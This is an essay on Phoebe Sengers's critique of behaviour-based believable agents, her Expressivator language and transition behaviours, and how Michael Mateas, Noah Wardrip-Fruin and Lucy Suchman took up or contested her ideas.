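# Phoebe Sengers's influence on Expressive AI, critical human-computer interaction and the study of AI as culture

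## What did Phoebe Sengers argue about artificial agents, and what did she build?

Phoebe Sengers is a computer scientist and cultural theorist at Cornell University. Cultural theory is the humanities tradition that studies the assumptions and meanings carried by practices and artefacts, including technical ones. In the 1990s, as a doctoral student in computer science and in literary and cultural theory at Carnegie Mellon University, Sengers argued that computer characters seemed lifeless because of how their makers divided them into parts, and she built a programming language to fix this. She described the work in her thesis, *Anti-Boxology* (1998), and more briefly in an essay, *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents* (2004). The thesis takes its title from a joke by the agent researchers Petta and Trappl, who used "boxology" for the habit of explaining the world as tidy black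 boxes that barely interact.

### Characters made of separate behaviours

Sengers worked in the Oz Project, Joseph Bates's research group at Carnegie Mellon. An agent is a program that acts in a physical or simulated world without step-by-step human control. The Oz researchers wanted to build believable agents, which are characters that seem alive and have a personality, whether or not they reason well. Bryan Loyall and Bates had designed a language called Hap for writing them. An author using Hap gives a character goals, such as "dance", and writes several behaviours for pursuing each goal in different situations. Each behaviour is a sequence of physical actions and further goals. The author can also set conditions that end a behaviour when it no longer makes sense, rank goals by priority, and specify pairs of goals that must never run together.

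Hap belonged to a wider movement called behaviour-based AI. Earlier researchers had divided a mind into faculties such as vision, language and planning, built each one separately, and put off joining them. When a team at the Stanford Research Institute did join them, in the robot Shakey, a single round of sensing, modelling, planning and acting could take more than an hour. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and others divided the agent by activity instead. Sleeping, foraging and hunting each had their own direct link from sensing to action and shared little information, and the program kept selecting whichever activity suited the moment. This approach quickly produced complete but simple creatures. However, researchers still had to join the separate behaviours, and Brooks himself said that building an agent that could combine more than a dozen was an open challenge.

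Sengers had met the problem first-hand. In 1992 a group of thirteen, including Oz members, used Hap to build *The Edge of Intention*, a small world of bouncing creatures called Woggles. Sleeping, dancing, moping and fighting each worked well alone. When these behaviours were combined, a Woggle might try to fight and sleep at the same time, a result its makers called "emergent nightmares". A Woggle startled awake could go through several activities with its eyes still shut, and others flickered between two behaviours until something in the world changed. With a deadline close, the team allowed only one major behaviour at a time and reset the body between them. This helped but did not solve the problem. Loyall attributed many of the faults to a bug in the way Hap handled conflicting goals. Sengers accepted this as part of the explanation, but wrote that designers who used the corrected version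 still had substantial trouble.

She found different forms of the same fault in other groups' agents. Bruce Blumberg's virtual dog Silas had such clear individual behaviours that its sudden switches between them looked more jarring.

In her explanation, a designer who wants to build an artificial dog watches a dog, picks out eating, sleeping and playing fetch, and programs each of them. These units are the designer's interpretation, and they are much more distinct than the behaviour of a real dog, which makes plenty of movements that fit no label and has no sharp moment at which one activity becomes another. The artificial dog has only the labelled units, so viewers who recognise them, as the designer hoped, also notice the breaks between them. Sengers called this division "atomization" and concluded that it led to a catch-22, because it makes agents incoherent, yet nobody can write or debug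 a large program without dividing it into modules. She even said that no clever new algorithm would help. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a handful of systems, and she admitted that one of them, Pattie Maes's agent architecture, was hard to judge without seeing it run.

### Reading a technical failure as a clue

Her way of treating such a dead end owes much to Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) looked back on several years of trying to reform AI from inside. He used the term "critical technical practice" for technical work that keeps questioning its own assumptions and uses the answers to build differently. Agre thought that some technical difficulties are superficial and pass, while others are symptoms of deep confusions in the field. He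 argued that a researcher who hits one of the latter should diagnose it as deeply as possible with the tools of philosophers, sociologists and literary critics, rework the underlying ideas, build again, and expect the next impasse to be more instructive. He said this requires "a split identity", with one foot in the craft of design and the other in critique.

Agre did not promise a clean break with existing methods, and he used his own work to show why. David Chapman, with some help from Agre, built Pengi, a program that played a video game. They meant it as an alternative to systems that plan everything in advance. Agre later saw that Pengi still had an overhead view of its world, as conventional programs did. He still thought the program was useful, but not the clear-cut alternative he and Chapman had hoped for.

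Sengers drew a method from Agre's writings: find the metaphor that underlies a technical field, think of its opposite, and build on the opposite. She also argued for joining computer science with cultural criticism. In *Practices for a Machine Culture*, Sengers (1999) argued that computer scientists know what can be built but learn to set aside whether it should be built and what will become of it. Cultural critics, in her view, know how unspoken assumptions favour one technology over another, but they tend to criticise practices without producing new ones, and they sometimes misread work they have never done. She wanted computing to become a humanist discipline, which she called "cultural informatics".

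### From the hospital ward to the story

Sengers called the incoherence of these agents "schizophrenia" and based an argument on the comparison. The psychiatrist R. D. Laing had described a patient, Julie, whose speech and gestures seemed to come from several "partial systems", each with its own centre of awareness and its own narrow memory. Sengers thought this closely resembled a description of a behaviour-based agent. Some patients also said they felt that they were machines.

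She then turned to the institutions that treated them. Erving Goffman's *Asylums* described how admission to a psychiatric hospital shapes a person into an object that the administration can process. From then on, the staff read whatever the patient says or does as a symptom. Laing complained that clinical language splits a person up in much the same way as the illness does, and leaves the psychiatrist trying to fit the pieces back together. In the thesis, Sengers made a parallel argument about the factory, where Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" broke skilled work into prescribed motions. On her account, the hospital, the factory and the AI laboratory all take a living activity out of its setting, divide it, treat each part separately, and reassemble something that no longer makes sense as a whole.

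Laing and his allies, known as antipsychiatrists, proposed to interpret patients in the context of their lives. One of the eleven cases that Laing published with Aaron Esterson concerned a woman who believed that other people controlled her thoughts. Her parents regularly told her that they knew better than she did what she was thinking, so her delusion made sense in the context of her family. The antipsychiatrists also considered the psychiatrist part of the patient's situation, because the observer's stance affects what the patient does and how that behavior appears.

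None of this proves anything about software, and Sengers did not insist that it did. She told doubtful engineers that they could treat it as a rule of thumb that when an agent's behavior becomes incoherent, it may help to put the agent back in its social and cultural context. She also did not accept all of antipsychiatry. In her thesis, she noted that schizophrenia is more common among patients' relatives even when they grow up apart, and she wrote that she did not mean to make light of anyone's suffering. Some later readers still objected to the analogy.

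Sengers connected psychiatry to programming through the psychologist Jerome Bruner's narrative psychology, which concerns how people make sense of one another. People explain an object by causes and rules, but they explain a person by a story about what she wanted, why she did one thing and then another, and how it fits the kind of person she is. Viewers will therefore look for a story in an agent's behaviour whether or not its designer has provided one, and a program that switches activities whenever an opportunity arises gives them no way to connect those activities. Sengers concluded that the real fault was the agents' lack of support for the viewer's storytelling, rather than the fragmentation itself, so an agent should display the cues from which a viewer can make a story.

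This is her way out of the catch-22. Programmers can keep their modules, because what needs joining is the behaviour the audience sees.

### The Expressivator

Sengers built this idea into the Expressivator, an extension of Hap. Its rule was to keep behaviours simple and put the effort into the connections between them. She observed that viewers mostly miss the subtle variations that please a programmer but read a great deal into a small cue. The Expressivator applies the rule through three devices.

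The first replaces the usual building blocks of a behaviour-based agent, which are physical actions, low-level behaviours made of those actions, and high-level behaviours made of low-level ones. These are all defined by what the agent has to do, whereas Sengers defined her units by what a viewer should understand. A *sign* is a small group of movements that a viewer will probably read in a particular way. The program represents it as a token with a label, such as "noticed possible insult", and optional details, such as who gave the insult. A *low-level signifier* combines signs and actions to show an immediate activity, such as banging one's head, and a *high-level signifier* combines several low-level signifiers to show a longer activity. The same movement can serve as a different sign in a different context.

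A *sign-management* system then records what the agent has shown. Viewers need to see several blows before they understand that the character is banging its head, so a behaviour posts its time-stamped token only once the viewer has probably understood, rather than as soon as the signifier starts running. Other behaviours check the record before selecting what to show next. The record holds the designer's estimate of what the viewer has understood, which the program cannot verify.

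The Expressivator's design centres on *transition behaviours*. When an ordinary agent changes activity, the new behaviour has no information about which one it follows or why. In the Expressivator, a background process called the trigger checks for a combination such as "exploring the world" and "the Overseer is approaching". It then records in memory which behaviour should stop, which should replace it, and the reason, such as "afraid_of_overseer". A second process, the daemon, reads that entry and acts out the reason before the new activity starts. The transition can also affect the new activity itself. For example, a character forced into a chore may keep throwing annoyed glances at whoever forced it.

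Transitions need the third device, *metalevel controls*, which let one behaviour inspect and change others. A behaviour can check what is running or has recently run, delete another behaviour, start a new one, add parts to it, alter its internal variables, or block its commands to the body. This breaks the behaviour-based principle that behaviours should interact as little as possible. Sengers acknowledged this and pointed out that Blumberg had already allowed something similar. Instead of spending hours on adjustments, the programmer could directly instruct the system to remove an unsuitable behaviour. Michael Mateas later adopted these devices in his own programming language.

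Sengers first used transitions to make the agent change gradually from one behaviour to the next. The agents stopped looking obviously bad, but they did not seem to mean anything by what they did. She went back to animation and narrative psychology, then redesigned the transitions to show why the agent was changing behaviour. Her revision is a small, well-documented instance of the cycle Agre had described.

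### A lamp in a junkyard

To try the language out, Sengers made the *Industrial Graveyard*, a virtual junkyard where a discarded lamp, the Patient, lives under a guard, the Overseer. She wrote the Patient in the Expressivator and the Overseer in plain Hap. The user plays an auditor for the company that runs the yard, and can move a surveillance camera or order the Overseer to harass the Patient, but cannot help it. A graph scores the Patient's goodness by how little its joints move, so a motionless lamp gets a perfect score. If the Patient gets excited, the Overseer comes over and knocks its light out. The timing and details vary, but the Overseer always kills the Patient in the end. Sengers meant the piece to parody virtual worlds that promise unlimited freedom, and to make users feel what it is like to judge a creature by numbers.

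One scene shows why transitions are needed. The Patient, a lamp, is reading a timetable posted on the fence when the Overseer comes up behind it and sets the clock to ten, the hour for exercise. Without a transition, the Patient starts exercising as soon as its sensors register the Overseer. This is fast and correct as problem-solving, but it baffles a viewer because nothing on the screen links the Overseer, the clock and the timetable to the sudden jumping.

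With the transition, the Patient glances at the Overseer and goes back to reading. Viewers have already seen how frightened it usually is, so they can probably guess that it has not yet registered the danger. Then, startled, it looks round again. It checks the time and the timetable, whirls to face the Overseer and exercises frantically, slackening as the Overseer moves away. The outcome is the same as without the transition, but Sengers pointed out that the first glance now relies on what viewers already know, the looks at the clock and timetable show the Patient's reasons, and its panic carries over into the exercise.

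Sengers did not establish that audiences understood the lamp better. Her essay works through only this one scene, and she conceded that one example was not full proof and that clearer cues did not necessarily mean better understanding. In the acknowledgements to her thesis, she thanked James Lester for help in designing a user study "which unfortunately never came into being". The case for the Expressivator therefore rests on her own analysis of scenes like this one and on informal remarks about how users reacted. Some of those remarks count against it, because the animation was weak enough that users sometimes could not read simple movements, and a transition does not help if a sigh looks like a cough. Hap made this worse because one part of the system issued commands and another carried them out in its own time, which ruled out exact timing.

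Sengers did report figures on a different concern, that the number of transitions would grow unmanageably. The Patient had eight high-level signifiers, and she needed 15 transitions between them, compared with 56 if every ordered pair had its own. For its sixteen low-level signifiers, she needed 25 rather than 240. The numbers were this low because low-level signifiers need links only within the same high-level activity, a few general-purpose transitions lead from any behaviour to a given one, and many of the remaining pairs make no practical sense. One author could therefore manage the method for one small character, but the figures don't show how well it would work with a large cast or a long drama.

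### Agents as communication

Sengers drew a general method from the project and called it socially situated AI. Behaviour-based researchers already insisted on studying an agent in its environment, but Sengers objected that they meant only its physical environment and left out the people who build, fund, watch and judge it. Her example is a robot that walks differently on carpet than elsewhere. Its program may contain no symbol for "carpet", but its designer had to divide the world into carpet and everything else in order to write it, so the designer's ideas are still in the machine.

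She put the method into three postulates:

1. One can evaluate an agent only in relation to its environment, and that environment includes its creators and observers as well as the objects around it.
2. Design should concentrate on how the agent interacts with its physical and social surroundings, and should take explicit account of the goals of everyone involved.
3. An agent is a representation. Its makers do not create life; they represent it, in ways that make sense within their own culture.

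The postulates rest on a change of metaphor, which Sengers made by following the method she had found in Agre. Many researchers treated autonomy as the essence of an agent. Lenny Foner wrote that without autonomy from its user an agent is "just a glorified front-end". Sengers accepted that the notion has its uses, but thought it hides how much designers and users are involved in everything an agent does. She proposed thinking of an agent as a communication from its maker to an audience, so that a good agent is one that gets its maker's idea of it across.

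Sengers credited Loyall and other builders of believable agents with turning attention from an agent's correctness to how the audience perceives it, so part of what later researchers share with her was already present in the Oz Project. She added a basis in cultural theory and extended the idea beyond entertainment to any agent whose purpose, methods or limits people need to understand, such as a partly autonomous robot that someone steers from a distance. She doubted that the Expressivator would suit a program that proves theorems, since abstract reasoning gives people little to watch. She described her work as close to that of Warren Sack, of Simon Penny, who had sat on her thesis committee, and of Mateas, who had also worked in the Oz Project.

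## What did Michael Mateas's Expressive AI take from Sengers, and where did it differ?

Michael Mateas worked in the Oz Project as a doctoral student and finished his thesis at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, four years after Sengers. His practice, which he called Expressive AI, treats art and AI research as one activity. An artist's idea raises technical questions that AI researchers have not yet asked, and the answers make new kinds of artwork possible. Mateas (2001), in *Expressive AI*, described an AI system as "both a messenger for and a message from the author". This is very close to Sengers's proposal that an agent is a communication from its maker to an audience. It is hard to tell how much he took from her, because they worked in the same laboratory and read many of the same authors.

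### Making sense of a machine, and shaping one

Mateas wanted to combine the approaches of artists and AI researchers. In his account, artists concentrate on communicating with their audience and treat the machine as a hack that needs no attention, while AI researchers concentrate on the machine and leave out the people who build and interpret it. He connected the two approaches through the idea of an affordance, a property of a thing that suggests what one can do with it, as a teapot's handle suggests gripping it. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea, and Donald Norman brought it into interface design.

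*Interpretive affordances* help an audience tell a story about what a system is doing and, if it is interactive, decide what to try next. *Authorial affordances* are the "hooks" an author can use to shape what the system does.

Office Plant #1, which Mateas built with the roboticist Marc Böhlen, is a desktop sculpture that sorts its owner's email into social and emotional categories and slowly changes its pose in response. Its plant-like shape, its handmade look and the loose match between mail and movement are interpretive affordances. Technical researchers tended to see an elaborate new-mail indicator, whereas Mateas wanted a presence that kept some mystery.

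Terminal Time, which Mateas made with Paul Vanouse and Steffi Domike, shows the effect of missing authorial affordances. An audience answers opinion-poll questions by applauding, and the program assembles a historical documentary that exaggerates the bias in the answers. Mateas (2002) recalled in his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Drama, Art and Artificial Intelligence*, that an early version linked the answers almost directly to specific passages about particular events. If the audience's main worry was earning a living, the makers wanted a film about the evils of capitalism, but that version gave them no way to express such a general rule.

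The 2001 paper cites Sengers's thesis for two purposes. One is a routine citation in a list of works that combine AI with cultural theory. The other is to illustrate interpretive affordances. Following Agre, Mateas noted that AI researchers always tell stories about what their systems are doing but rarely design for this storytelling. People who practise Expressive AI design for it deliberately, and his example was Sengers, who added transitions so that an audience could narrate an agent's behaviour. He treated her as already practising this kind of design but did not say that the idea came from her. When he rewrote the passage for his thesis, he replaced her example with Office Plant #1.

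### What ABL took from the Expressivator

Mateas drew on Sengers much more specifically in his programming. He reimplemented Hap in Java as ABL (A Behavior Language) to write the characters of *Façade*, an interactive drama he made with Andrew Stern. A running ABL character keeps a tree of its current goals and behaviours, which a meta-behaviour can inspect and change.

Programmers call this ability reflection. Mateas wrote that Hap's design had included it from the start, but that until Sengers's work on transitions, people generally used it to read the tree rather than to modify it. For example, Em, the Oz Project's emotion system, monitored changes in the tree and generated emotions from them without altering it. Mateas clearly credits Sengers with a particular technical step, using reflection to modify the tree, though his word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

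Reflection in Hap required some knowledge of the language's internals. ABL gives each part of the behaviour tree a matching record in the character's memory. A meta-behaviour can use that record to check a goal's priority or whether it is suspended, and to make the goal fail, succeed, pause or restart. It can overwrite only a few properties directly, because some changes would leave the tree inconsistent. Mateas wanted reflection to become a standard tool for authors, but he thought such a powerful feature was useless without known patterns for applying it. He named Sengers's transitions as one such pattern.

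Mateas also wrote that Sengers's sign-management system inspired ABL's "post" annotation. When an author marks a step with "post", ABL adds a time-stamped record to memory once the step ends, giving the goal, the character who pursued it and whether it succeeded. These records track what a character has finished doing, whereas Sengers's tokens recorded what a viewer had probably understood. In Mateas's example, a Woggle playing follow-the-leader gives up if it has had to catch up three times in thirty seconds, regardless of what a viewer has understood. He explained that an author could still use the annotation in Sengers's way, by marking the steps that work as signs and writing further behaviours to recognise larger patterns, but ABL doesn't require this.

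Another device in *Façade* is closer to Sengers's original idea. A writer can mark the word in a line of dialogue at which the "gist" of the moment has come across, and the program tracks whether the character has reached it. Like Sengers's tokens, the marker records the writer's estimate of what the audience has grasped. Mateas did not cite her for it, so this may be only a resemblance.

Mateas also proposed extending Sengers's transitions to several characters at once. Sengers had studied Pixar's short film *Luxo Jr.* and noticed that animators coordinate transitions between characters, which the Expressivator did not support. ABL characters can share a goal. One announces that it intends to begin, and the others accept or refuse, through messages the audience cannot see. If a Woggle silently refuses an invitation to play, viewers may think it never noticed. Mateas suggested letting authors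 attach visible behaviour to each step of this negotiation, so that viewers could recognise a refusal. His thesis lists this as future work and gives only a sketch of the code.

### Interruptions in *Façade*

In *Façade*, the player visits Grace and Trip, a couple whose marriage is collapsing, and can type anything to them. Mateas and Stern (2008) write in *Writing Façade* that they released it in July 2005 and that more than 150,000 people had since downloaded it.

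The drama consists of short units called beats. In one beat, Grace complains about her decorating, Trip insists it looks fine, and each wants the player's support. If the player says the armoire is ugly, a meta-behaviour stops the current goal and suspends the rest of the beat. It then inserts a new goal, in which Grace says she has been waiting for someone to admit that, and lets the beat continue. Mateas and Stern changed running behaviours, as Sengers had for her transitions, but they did so to let the player redirect a scene.

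In *Façade*, Trip may be mixing a drink when his next line calls for a gesture with both hands. Hap could suspend one of the conflicting actions and resume it later, but Mateas found that a resumed behaviour made little sense, because the interruption had disturbed the context in which viewers understood it. He noted that Sengers had made a similar argument for transitions between behaviours. ABL could support such transitions, but Mateas and Stern "often instead just restart a behavior from the beginning". Where necessary they wrote a "retry" version, in which the character re-establishes the situation without repeating itself exactly.

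A transition explains to the viewer why a character is changing activity, while a retry brings the viewer back into the interrupted activity. Mateas reported no comparison of the two, but his choice shows that a designer who knew Sengers's method well and had the tools for it found something simpler good enough for much of one drama.

Both researchers also turned away from autonomy as the ideal for a character, Sengers because she thought it hid the roles of designer and audience, and Mateas because he found autonomous characters hard to direct. If two characters' argument must reveal a secret at a certain moment, for example, an author who has given them independent motives has to arrange for the secret to emerge from their reactions to each other. In *Façade*, the beats therefore supply the characters' higher-level goals, and Grace and Trip would do almost nothing without the component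 that selects the beats. On a scale from 0 for strong character autonomy to 100 for complete control by the story, Mateas placed *Façade* at about 70 and earlier Oz work at about 30, citing a conversation with Bates.

### The exchange of 2004

In January 2004, *electronic book review* published responses to Sengers's essay by Mateas and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, along with Sengers's answers to both. In *Michael Mateas responds*, Mateas (2004) agreed completely that an AI system is a representation. He objected mainly that Sengers had built her method around agents. Terminal Time uses AI to make art, but it counts as an agent only if one broadens the word "until it is vacuous". He asked what would change if "AI system" replaced "agent" in her three postulates.

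The example is less decisive than it looks, because people may look for intentions in Terminal Time much as they do in a character. In his thesis, Mateas imagined an audience member explaining the film by saying that the program was now "trying to make the point that religion is bad". Sengers's account of how viewers make stories could therefore apply to Terminal Time even if her software does not.

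Mateas also argued that criticism alone is not enough, because the critical theorist's tools are mainly "tools of negation". They expose assumptions, but a critical technical practice must also produce results that other AI researchers recognise as knowledge. He borrowed an image from Simon Penny, who described his own practice as standing on the three legs of art, technical work and cultural theory. Mateas did not fault Sengers for lacking any of these. In his reading, she used her critique of institutions to identify the problem, and AI and Bruner's narrative psychology to do the constructive work.

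In *Phoebe Sengers responds in turn*, Sengers (2004) conceded that "Socially Situated Agent Design" might be a better name for her method, but she defended her choice of agents. Researchers describe agents as existing independently of their makers and audience, so within AI her postulates seem least likely to hold for agents, and other systems should be easier to put in a social context. She said that the postulates hold for any computational system, and that in this general form they are simply the postulates of human-computer interaction.

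This answers the question about the postulates, but it does not show that signs and transitions would help anyone design a system like Terminal Time. It also makes the general claim less original. Sengers acknowledged this when she said agent builders should adopt what practitioners of human-computer interaction had "known all along".

Sengers was less convinced by the three legs. She wrote that her own practice would be "very wobbly" on them, since the narrative psychology leg was much shorter than the others and she regarded it as part of her cultural theory. She proposed instead that a critical technical practice could join technical work to any other practice that has a critical perspective at its core. But she granted that criticising a technical approach would be difficult without another discipline to suggest a concrete alternative, which is close to what Mateas had argued.

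They also differed over where the work begins. As Sengers read him, Agre required a critical technical practice to start from a technical problem, and her work on agents had done so. Mateas starts with something he wants to communicate, and the technical problems follow from it. Sengers joked that it was tempting to "crow" about her own approach being more authentic, but she used his work as an example of why Agre's requirement was unhelpful. She argued that if the technical and philosophical problems are two sides of the same coin, one can start with either. Mateas's practice thus supported a change in her account of the tradition.

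### An alliance that Mateas distrusted

Mateas used the term "interactionist AI" for work, including behaviour-based AI, that locates intelligence in a body's continuous interaction with its surroundings. Classical AI instead locates it in symbolic reasoning inside a mind. Many artists and cultural theorists favoured interactionist AI, and Mateas tried to explain why in his thesis.

Cultural theorists had long criticised the Enlightenment picture of a mind separate from the body, which they saw as helping to justify the subjugation of women and people of colour. Interactionist researchers seemed to be reaching a similar conclusion through engineering. People then applied some of the political argument's moral judgement to the technical work, associating interactionist AI with freedom and classical AI with oppression. Classical AI's failed predictions made it easy to describe the shift between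 them as progress.

Mateas thought artists should resist this alliance, because both schools of AI pursue goals that conflict with their own. Researchers in both want competence at a defined task, objective measurement and general principles, while an artist makes a particular work and judges it by what an audience experiences. He also objected on practical grounds, because Terminal Time relied heavily on classical techniques, including formal logic, which an artist committed to the interactionist side might never have considered.

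In his thesis, Mateas warned artists against aligning themselves too strongly with "interactionist techniques". The warning applies to Sengers only in part. Mateas cited her thesis among works whose discussion had been shaped by the debate between the two schools, but he cited Alison Adam as the theorist who explicitly made the alliance. Sengers had directed much of her criticism at behaviour-based AI itself, so it is fairer to say that she adopted its focus on agents than that she allied herself with it. When Mateas replied to her in 2004, he reused the sentence containing his warning but replaced "interactionist techniques" with "the notion of agent". The two later returned to interactionist AI in a paper with Lucian Leahu.

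### Influence or a shared education?

Mateas named the techniques he took from Sengers, so there is little doubt about that influence. The evidence suggests that the broader idea of Expressive AI came more from the Oz Project as a whole. Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, had already set out the group's view that a character succeeds if the audience finds it believable, and that artists need fine control over what they create. The group wanted to build "a new canvas and paint brush, not paint-by-number kits". Mateas later called these two concerns interpretive and authorial affordances.

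In 1999, Mateas described research on believable agents as "a stance or viewpoint from which all of AI is reconstructed", and in 2001 he used the same words to describe AI-based art. He also reused a table contrasting the goals of believable agents with those of AI, replacing "personality" with "poetics".

Sengers may have contributed to this shared outlook, since Mateas thanks her and four other Oz members in the review for conversations that shaped his understanding. Its bibliography lists the theses of Loyall, Scott Neal Reilly and Peter Weyhrauch but not hers. He may have compiled it before she finished her thesis, since none of the dated entries is later than 1997.

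Mateas's later work on games suggests that he had other sources for the idea of readable behaviour, and a different standard for it. In a second paper called *Expressive AI*, he drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the AI researcher Allen Newell to argue that people understand complex systems by assuming they have goals. He did not mention Sengers in the argument. His main example was *Pac-Man*, whose designer, Toru Iwatani, gave each of the four ghosts its own way of moving. Players disagree about what the ghosts are doing, and Mateas took this as a sign of success because it gives the ghosts an apparent inner life. Sengers, by contrast, told Suchman that her design of the Patient left the audience little room for interpretation.

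Mateas named Sengers, Agre, Penny and Warren Sack as influences on the critical side of his practice. Penny had served on both Mateas's and Sengers's thesis committees. Mateas credited Agre as the first researcher to combine a sustained cultural critique of AI with building systems. Sengers was the closest precedent, because she had applied Agre's programme to Hap in the laboratory where Mateas worked, but he did not say that he came to Agre through her.

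Mateas and Sengers were certainly in close contact. In his thesis, Mateas thanked Sengers for "intellectual and emotional companionship" in the lonely work between fields. They also co-edited a book, *Narrative Intelligence*, which his 2001 paper lists as forthcoming with a chapter on Terminal Time. The book is good evidence that they exchanged ideas, but it does not show which ideas came from whom.

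## How did scholars of games, digital media and science studies use her argument, and what did they object to?

The digital media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin put Sengers and Mateas into a single history. In early 2008 he posted drafts of his book *Expressive Processing* (MIT Press, 2009) on the blog Grand Text Auto and invited readers to comment. The book treats the inner workings of games and digital fictions as designed things that a critic can interpret. Wardrip-Fruin was close to the people he wrote about. He had met Mateas and Andrew Stern in 1999 at a symposium that Mateas and Sengers organised, and Wardrip-Fruin, Mateas and Stern all wrote for the blog.

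### A fault that games shared

Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.4*, adopted almost all of Sengers's diagnosis. He quoted her account of the Woggles and her claim that other laboratories' agents had the same fault. He connected the diagnosis to finite-state machines, a common way of controlling game characters, in which a character is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as patrolling or attacking. In his version, programmers had taken the wrong point of view by asking what the character should be able to do and what it should do next, whereas an actor chooses actions that will communicate.

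He also described two systems outside the Oz Project that solved the same problem without transition behaviours. In *The Sims*, meters show each character's needs, so a player who has watched the bladder meter fall understands why the character stops what it is doing and heads for the bathroom. Improv, a project led by Ken Perlin at New York University, blended its animations smoothly and usually gave its characters a scripted storyline.

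Wardrip-Fruin used Sengers's mechanism and her point about audiences, but less of her cultural theory. He named narrative psychology as the Expressivator's inspiration and described it as an approach that refuses to see patients as sets of disconnected symptoms. In Sengers's essay, that refusal comes from antipsychiatry, while narrative psychology explains how people make sense of one another. His draft leaves out her argument about institutions and does not mention Laing, Goffman or the criticism of psychiatric hospitals.

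A reader who signed as Mark commented that Sengers had made two separable criticisms. The first is that agents become incoherent because programmers divide them into separate behaviours, and the second is that an agent is a communication from designer to audience, so simulating a creature is not an end in itself. Mark thought the second had the clearer influence on *Façade*, where the current beat directs most of the action and independent behaviour fills in small details. He added that Sengers might reject the separation, because in her view it is a mistake to think of people as independent agents, in life as well as in stories. Wardrip-Fruin agreed that the criticisms differ. He had used the second in essays about his own project, *The Impermanence Agent*, but not in the book draft.

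He faulted the Expressivator itself for having no place for a drama manager, an offstage component that steers the story. The Oz group had wanted flexible characters so that a drama manager could direct them. It had tried the idea with live actors in a mock bus station, where a director gave them instructions through headphones while a participant who had come to buy a ticket was drawn into a robbery.

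Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.5*, wrote that *Façade* took the Expressivator's "auto-critique of Hap" further by letting characters share goals. The lamp and the Overseer in the *Industrial Graveyard* could only sense each other and react. In his view, the assumption that characters had to act independently "hobbled" the makers of all the earlier systems. This is a pointed criticism of Sengers, who had argued against autonomy as the defining idea of an agent but, on his reading, had kept it in her software.

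In the next instalment, *EP 8.6*, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) called the insistence on autonomous agents part of AI's "baggage". The game AI programmer Richard Evans objected that a character can be both autonomous and a coordinated performer. He argued that independent characters working within a script produce variations that nobody has to write by hand, and that *Façade* required so much authoring because it lacked such characters. Stern disputed that explanation, estimating that about three quarters of the project's six person-years went into building the system and working out how to write for it. But he agreed with Evans that autonomy has strengths as well as weaknesses. Wardrip-Fruin accepted the objection and said he would rewrite the passage to present autonomy and coordination as choices for the designer. That brought him closer to Sengers, who had accepted that autonomy could be a useful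 notion.

Transition behaviours also appear in work that does not cite her. *To date or not to date?*, by Bída, Brom and Popelová (around 2011), describes a small teaching game in which two teenagers walk to the cinema and the player tries to provoke a break-up. Each behaviour has stages for starting, running, freezing when something more urgent interrupts, resuming and finishing. When a character switches behaviours, the old one can play an outgoing movement and the new one an incoming movement. The two movements fit together because each behaviour has information about the other. The paper cites Mateas's thesis as the source for ABL, so Bída and colleagues may have met the idea through him, or they may have arrived at it themselves. They presented transitions as a practical requirement and made no cultural argument for them.

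### Suchman's objections

Engineers could use the mechanism without the theory, and Lucy Suchman thought the two were poorly joined to begin with. In *Lucy Suchman responds (excerpt)*, Suchman (2004) wrote that the cultural critique and the description of the software in Sengers's essay stayed next to each other "in uneasy (dis)association". She compared herself, as a reader of the essay, to a psychiatrist facing a patient whose several stories do not fit together. She had been following the discussion of schizophrenia with growing interest when the essay moved without warning to the world of agent builders, with its own characters and problems. She asked what would happen if Sengers presented the work as a new genre of animation, in which a computer generates the movements and the aim is to communicate, rather than as the design of an agent system.

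In her reply, Sengers accepted that the essay demanded effort from the reader, but defended its movement between cultural critique and agent building. As she understood it, Suchman's advice could mean letting the cultural critique drive the project, giving up on existing ways of building agents and starting a radically new practice. Sengers saw some use in that, but thought critics must at least sometimes enter the agent builders' world and address its problems, or the builders would have no reason to listen. She accepted that this left no single coherent perspective covering the whole, and expected the two sides to come together only case by case, around particular projects.

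Suchman's other objection concerns what it means to understand someone. A designed narrative, even a moving and interactive one, helps an audience comprehend what its author has settled. People dealing with one another instead engage in what Suchman called "the coproduction of mutual intelligibility". If one speaker misreads another, the second can notice and correct the mistake, and they may arrive at a meaning that neither had at the start. In ordinary life, no hidden author stipulates a person's reasons and checks that they have been understood, and she wrote that no one can definitively track what has been communicated.

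This last point applies to the Expressivator's sign-management system, which receives no response from the viewer. Sengers's own essay makes the objection harder to dismiss. In it, she listed "negotiability" among the properties of narrative that an agent should support, and told designers to respect the audience's part in making meaning instead of overriding it. The Expressivator handles context well enough, since the same movement can be a different sign at a different point in the story. However, the designer decides which sign it is, so the viewer has little to negotiate.

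Sengers largely agreed. She replied that life is not a story, and that the Patient is therefore not alive. She still wanted to tell stories about life, as long as an audience can trace each one to an accountable teller. For this reason she had made the Patient an obvious cartoon and given the *Industrial Graveyard* an unfriendly interface, so that nobody would mistake it for a nature documentary with an all-knowing narrator. She also wrote that the story the Patient enacts was her own, and cited her 1995 essay on institutionalisation. On negotiability, she conceded that she served up "prepackaged narrative". She had fixed all the behaviours and transitions in advance, and the system's task was to convey those decisions to the user intact.

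Sengers contrasted the Patient with Petit Mal, a robot built by the artist Simon Penny. Its program does little more than navigate and avoid obstacles, but people regularly see much more complicated behaviour in it. Penny was not trying to convey any particular reading. Sengers called the robot "interpretationally plastic" and thought that this gave it a liveliness the Patient lacked, but she could not see how Penny might add more complex behaviour without sharply narrowing what people could read into it. The Patient was near one extreme, understandable complexity, and Petit Mal was near the other, freedom of interpretation. She suggested trying for something in between.

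Petit Mal answers only half of Suchman's objection. Onlookers can interpret the robot as they like, but it takes no part in the interpretation and cannot correct their mistakes. Their private interpretations are no more a joint product than a single interpretation supplied by the designer. A design midway between the two machines would not necessarily come any closer to understanding in Suchman's sense.

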